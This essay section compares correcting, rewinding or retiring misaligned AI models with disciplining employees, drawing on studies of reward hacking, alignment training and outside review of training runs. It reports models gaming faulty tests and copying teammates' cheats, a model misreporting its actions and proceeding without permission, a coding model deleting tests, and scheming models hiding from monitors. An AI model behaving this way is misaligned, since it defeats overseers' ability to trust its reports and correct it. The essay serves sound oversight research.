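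Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison between correcting models and disciplining staff, so this section infers one from separate studies of each. The closest is an article in the human resources press, People Managing People's *The part of AI alignment that belongs to people leaders*, which describes a panel that disagreed about the Hugging Face intrusion. One speaker argued that the models had only followed their instructions to hack aggressively, and that the real failure was a test environment too weak to contain them. An Anthropic researcher flatly disagreed. Managers have much the same argument when deciding whether to blame an employee or the workplace.

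The longer of the two posts on training against monitors also compares models to people, and finds the analogy unclear but mildly encouraging. People guide themselves by imperfect measures of success, such as grades and income. Some do well on all of them and are still unhappy, while others balance many measures and live well. In the comments, the author adds that parents don't usually leave some situations out of a child's upbringing just to test whether the rest of it worked.

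The author admits that the argument about parents is imperfect, and it probably doesn't apply to models. Parents don't need to reserve situations for testing, because school, friends and jobs put the child in new ones for years. A developer that trains on every situation it can think of may have to wait for customers to find the remaining faults.

### How models differ from employees

Retraining adjusts a model's weights directly, so a model can't skip a training example the way hospital employees could close the phishing page after a few seconds. This favors retraining, and it may be why some corrections of models have had much larger effects than any workplace course. But the change can be incomplete. When Wang and colleagues retrained a misaligned GPT-4o on good health advice, the "toxic persona" pattern inside the model weakened but did not return to its normal level. A developer can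 at least look for such a remnant, which an employer can't do with a person.

Developers can also test a model in private as often as they like. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent. An insurer could not test its sales manager this way before deciding whether to keep him. This favors retraining, because a developer that learns from private tests that a correction failed can try something else before anyone is hurt. The advantage shrinks if the model can tell tests from real use.

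Being able to rewind a model weakens the case for both patching and full retirement. An employer that dismisses someone loses all of that person's experience, but a developer that goes back to an earlier checkpoint loses only the training since then, provided it saved the right checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein had no intermediate checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they tried to create some by training it in installments. Small installments produced no measurable change, and large ones skipped the point at which the model became misaligned. They had more success with training steps 3% of the usual size, which avoided 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the new skill. *V and V takes on pacing the frontier* suggests splitting training runs into phases to catch problems earlier, which would also leave less training to discard when rewinding.

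A fault in a model is shared by every copy, and this favors withdrawal. Suppose a course reforms 90% of the people who take it. An employer that sends 100 offenders can expect about ten to offend again. If a correction has a 90% chance of working on a model, there is a 10% chance that it fails in every copy at once. The expected number of failures is the same, but the developer could have thousands of them on the same day. (A correction that works also reaches every copy, which makes retraining a model much cheaper than retraining a workforce.)

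Retiring a model also has an advantage over dismissing an employee. A dismissed financial adviser can take bad habits to a competitor, but no one else can use a retired model if its developer keeps the weights secure.

A replacement model may have the same fault as the model it replaces. An insurer that replaces a manager gets someone who grew up in a different family and learned the job elsewhere, but a developer usually trains its next model on much of the same data, with similar rewards. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that current AI systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing code that only works on the test cases. If the way developers score models causes this, a new model scored the same way will probably do it too.

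OpenAI's recent models show that a replacement can be better or worse than the model before it. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, after changes that ranged from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the company then canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.1 was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without asking permission.

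### A new model in the same surroundings

If an employee cheats because the whole office does, their replacement will probably cheat too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found a similar effect in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the automatic tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents had instructions not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent counted as cheating if it got around the tests, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

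Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could see a record of their teammates' code, marked accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it didn't. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model's weights were the same in every case. A developer that saw the 94% figure might retire the model, even though much of the problem was in the shared record.

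The wording of the instructions also affected cheating. In the first round, before agents had any teammate's work to copy, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Without it, team agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68.

Cheating spread even when an AI reviewer caught it. The reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate helped much more if it came before the system accepted the cheat. Of the agents who were warned, 20% cheated when the earlier cheat had no label and 82% cheated when it was marked accepted.

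The choice of model still mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so switching to it would have solved the problem in this setting. Vaid warns that models may rank differently elsewhere, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Two of the experiments come close to testing a replacement. In the first, agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record, and 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. In the second, a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and the rates were 39% and 32% respectively. A new session in cleaner surroundings therefore removed most of the effect without any retraining.

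These experiments don't show how often cheating spreads in real work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. They do suggest that, before choosing a remedy, a developer could test the old model in clean surroundings and the proposed replacement in the old ones. If both models cheat only in the old surroundings, the developer should fix the surroundings first.

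### How much a passed test should count

Suppose the engineers who patched the invented coding model think there is a 0.6 probability that the fix is real, and a 0.4 probability that it is only a surface change. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.) A model with a real fix passes their test 99% of the time, but so do 80% of models with a surface fix, because the test closely resembles the training examples. If the model passes, Bayes' rule gives:

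P(real fix, given a pass) = (0.6 × 0.99) ÷ (0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.80) = 0.594 ÷ 0.914 ≈ 0.65

The engineers have learned very little. Now suppose they use a held-out test that only 20% of surface fixes pass:

P(real fix, given a pass) = 0.594 ÷ (0.594 + 0.4 × 0.20) = 0.594 ÷ 0.674 ≈ 0.88

A model with a real fix does equally well on both tests, so the held-out test is more informative only because a model with a surface fix usually fails it. If the model fails the held-out test, the probability that its fix is real falls to about 0.02.

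As with Anthropic's bumpers, more tests help only if their results are independent. If they are, passing ten tests as weak as the first would raise the probability to about 0.93. The GPT-4o model that Dubiński and colleagues corrected passed the standard questions about misalignment and did about as well as the original on a separate test of truthfulness. But it still sometimes misbehaved when a prompt contained a coding cue. Neither test included the cue, so passing both was little better evidence than passing one.

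The engineers also have to consider the costs. Write p for the probability that the fix is real and q for the probability that a replacement would have the same fault. H is the harm a faulty model would do in use, and W is the cost of withdrawing the current one. Retiring it has the lower expected cost if:

(1 − p) × H > W + q × H

If q is 0.02, retirement is the better choice after the weak test when H is more than about three times W, and after the held-out test when H is more than about ten times W. If the replacement comes from the same faulty training and q is 0.2, retirement is worse after the held-out test for any positive W, because the replacement is more likely to be faulty than the patched model (0.2 versus 0.12).

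### The case for retraining

Supporters of retraining point out that nearly all alignment training already rewards behavior that looks good to an imperfect judge, and that today's models are mostly helpful and honest as a result. They argue that correcting a fault continues the process that made the model useful, and that starting from a mostly well-behaved model lowers the risk of teaching it to hide misbehavior. It is still unclear which signs of misbehavior to train on and which to keep for testing.

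Retraining is most likely to work when developers know what kind of data caused the misalignment. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) studied models that had become broadly misaligned after training on harmful examples, including bad medical advice. A short round of training on corrected answers reduced the misalignment more than an equal amount of generic training, and the models kept their skill at the task. Corrected answers to other medical questions worked about as well as corrected answers to the questions in the harmful examples. Developers may therefore be able to repair a model without finding every bad example, if they know what the examples were about.

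In the same study, correcting harmful examples before training reduced misalignment more than deleting them did. A developer that goes back to an earlier checkpoint might therefore do better to rewrite the bad data than to remove it.

### The case for going back

Supporters of rewinding want developers to use tests to choose between models, not to train them. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, MacDermott compares training a model against a test to looking for a French speaker by putting up a poster that offers a million pounds for translating a certain sentence. Passersby who speak no French will look up the translation.

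MacDermott's earlier example, in which discarding failed models produces an aligned one half the time, assumes that each new attempt has an independent 10% chance of working. A commenter on the post objected that attempts are likely to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of a developer's training methods work and a 50% chance that none do. The average is still 10%, and the test still passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. A developer that keeps trying until a model passes will get an aligned model about 69% of the time if some methods work, and never if none do. This lowers the overall chance of getting an aligned model from 50% to about 35%.

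MacDermott also concedes that a weak test can't make up for a poor set of methods. If 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Going back is therefore most useful when the developer has a good test and a specific reason to think the next attempt will be different.

### The case for retirement

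Supporters of retirement worry most about models that deliberately deceive their developers. In the longer post on monitors, the author is fairly optimistic about retraining and would use it for cheating and careless work, but would probably not deploy a model caught scheming. A good result from retraining such a model could mean either success or better concealment. If developers only suspect scheming, the author thinks further training is more realistic than shutting the model down.

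A company may need a lot of convincing before it gives up a valuable model. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that strong and expensive action requires persuasive evidence, which will probably have to come from the model's behavior rather than its internal activity. This is a problem for supporters of retirement, because a capable scheming model would avoid leaving such evidence. Redwood also notes that researchers can study detected misalignment to learn how to prevent or remove it, which is another reason to keep a retired model's weights.

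### Letting outsiders review the training

Each of these options depends on knowing what happened in training, and usually only the developer knows. Apollo Research proposes that third parties routinely review the training runs of leading models as well as test the finished product. It argues mainly that scheming may be easier to see partway through training. A model that is still learning to deceive its graders will probably write out some of its reasoning and make mistakes. Later training may remove the mistakes and shorten the reasoning, so that the final model appears not to scheme.

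Apollo describes three levels of review, which could begin with the least intrusive:

- **Testing checkpoints.** Reviewers test copies of the model saved during training. The developer can run the tests itself and return the results, so reviewers don't need to see any training data.
- **Inspecting data.** Reviewers examine the training examples, the tasks and rewards used in RL, and records of what the model did. They can then find out whether training actually rewarded deception.
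- **Reviewing decisions.** The developer shares a log of the warning signs it saw and what it did about each one.

The log would be especially useful for judging a patch. If a developer sees alarming reasoning in a model, it may add training examples with nicer-looking reasoning. Doing this once may be harmless, but if the developer does it every time something alarming appears, the effect becomes hard to distinguish from training the model to pass a monitor's checks. An outsider who saw only the final model would not know whether the developer had done this twice or 50 times.

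A review could also help a developer choose between patching and rewinding. Apollo points out that a fault from one bad dataset is probably easier to fix than one from general pressure across hundreds of training tasks. Employees of AI companies have told Apollo that they can usually trace faults to a local cause. They may be right, but a team in a hurry to release a model has an incentive to reach this conclusion, and nobody outside the company can check it.

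Developers object that reviewers would see some of their most valuable secrets. Apollo proposes keeping the data on the developer's own machines and starting with old training runs or short stretches of a recent one. It expects reviews to cause little delay because they can take place during training, whereas tests of a finished model hold up its release.

Other objections are stronger. If a fault is easy to find in the final model, it doesn't matter how the model got there, and Apollo agrees that ordinary testing is enough for such faults. No one yet knows how much corrective pressure is too much, so reviewers would have no standard to apply to the log. Apollo sees only a somewhat above 50% chance that scheming would be visible during training and much harder to find afterward. It also plans to carry out these reviews itself, so it has a stake in the idea.

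Inspecting data can also fail to catch harmful training. Qureshi, introducing an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, describes how Evans's team got a model to identify as Adolf Hitler by training it on 90 innocuous facts, such as a favorite soup and composer, which would have passed even a very thorough safety audit. Reviewers who inspect data therefore need to test checkpoints as well.

OpenAI has accepted part of the argument. In an August 2026 statement quoted by Mowshowitz, it said that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. Outside reviewers could check whether it has that evidence.

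### What should decide the choice

The invented coding model shows how five considerations might settle a real case.

Engineers should first find out how narrow the fault is. If the model deletes tests but is honest in every other kind of work, retraining has a good chance of working. If it also invents sales figures and misreports its own actions, the deleted tests were probably a symptom of a broader problem, and retraining aimed only at the deletions would leave the other faults in place. Engineers can't assume the fault is narrow just because one customer complained.

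Developers also need to know what caused the problem. If a faulty checker rewarded the model for deleting tests, they can repair the checker and return to a checkpoint from before that training. If they can't find the cause, going back is risky because the next run may go wrong in the same way. Software for managing ordinary prediction models, such as those that forecast demand, can make a similar distinction. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) proposes that a system that has returned to an older model because of corrupted data must wait before it retrains, with no exceptions. If it went back only because the new model performed poorly, strong evidence can end the wait early. Those prediction models don't hide their faults, but a rule like this would also stop a hurried AI developer from retraining on the bad data that caused the problem.

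The third consideration is whether developers still have good tests that they haven't used in training. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that what developers leave out of training determines how well they can measure alignment and how much retraining will cost. Engineers who have trained on every example of dishonesty they could think of can't tell whether another round of retraining has worked. They should get new tests, ideally written by someone else, before they try it.

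How much harm another failure would do matters as much as how likely it is. If customers keep backups and a monitor blocks the deletion of tests, another failure wastes an afternoon. If the same model maintains hospital software, even a 0.12 chance that the fix is superficial is far too high, and the engineers should withdraw the model from that work even if they keep using it elsewhere.

Finally, withdrawing a model has drawbacks, which are usually smallest before release. OpenAI could hold back GPT-6.1 Astra without taking anything away from customers, who still had GPT-6 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying that the new model "didn't quite meet the bar". Once customers have built their work around a model, withdrawing it may push them to a competitor's model with worse faults. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping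 an older version ready to replace it.

For the coding model, the best choice is probably to rewind to the checkpoint from before the fault and retrain on corrected tasks. The engineers know which reward caused the fault, and customers can use the previous version in the meantime. If the retrained model still deletes tests, the engineers were wrong about the cause, and patching that model would be hard to justify until they find the real cause.
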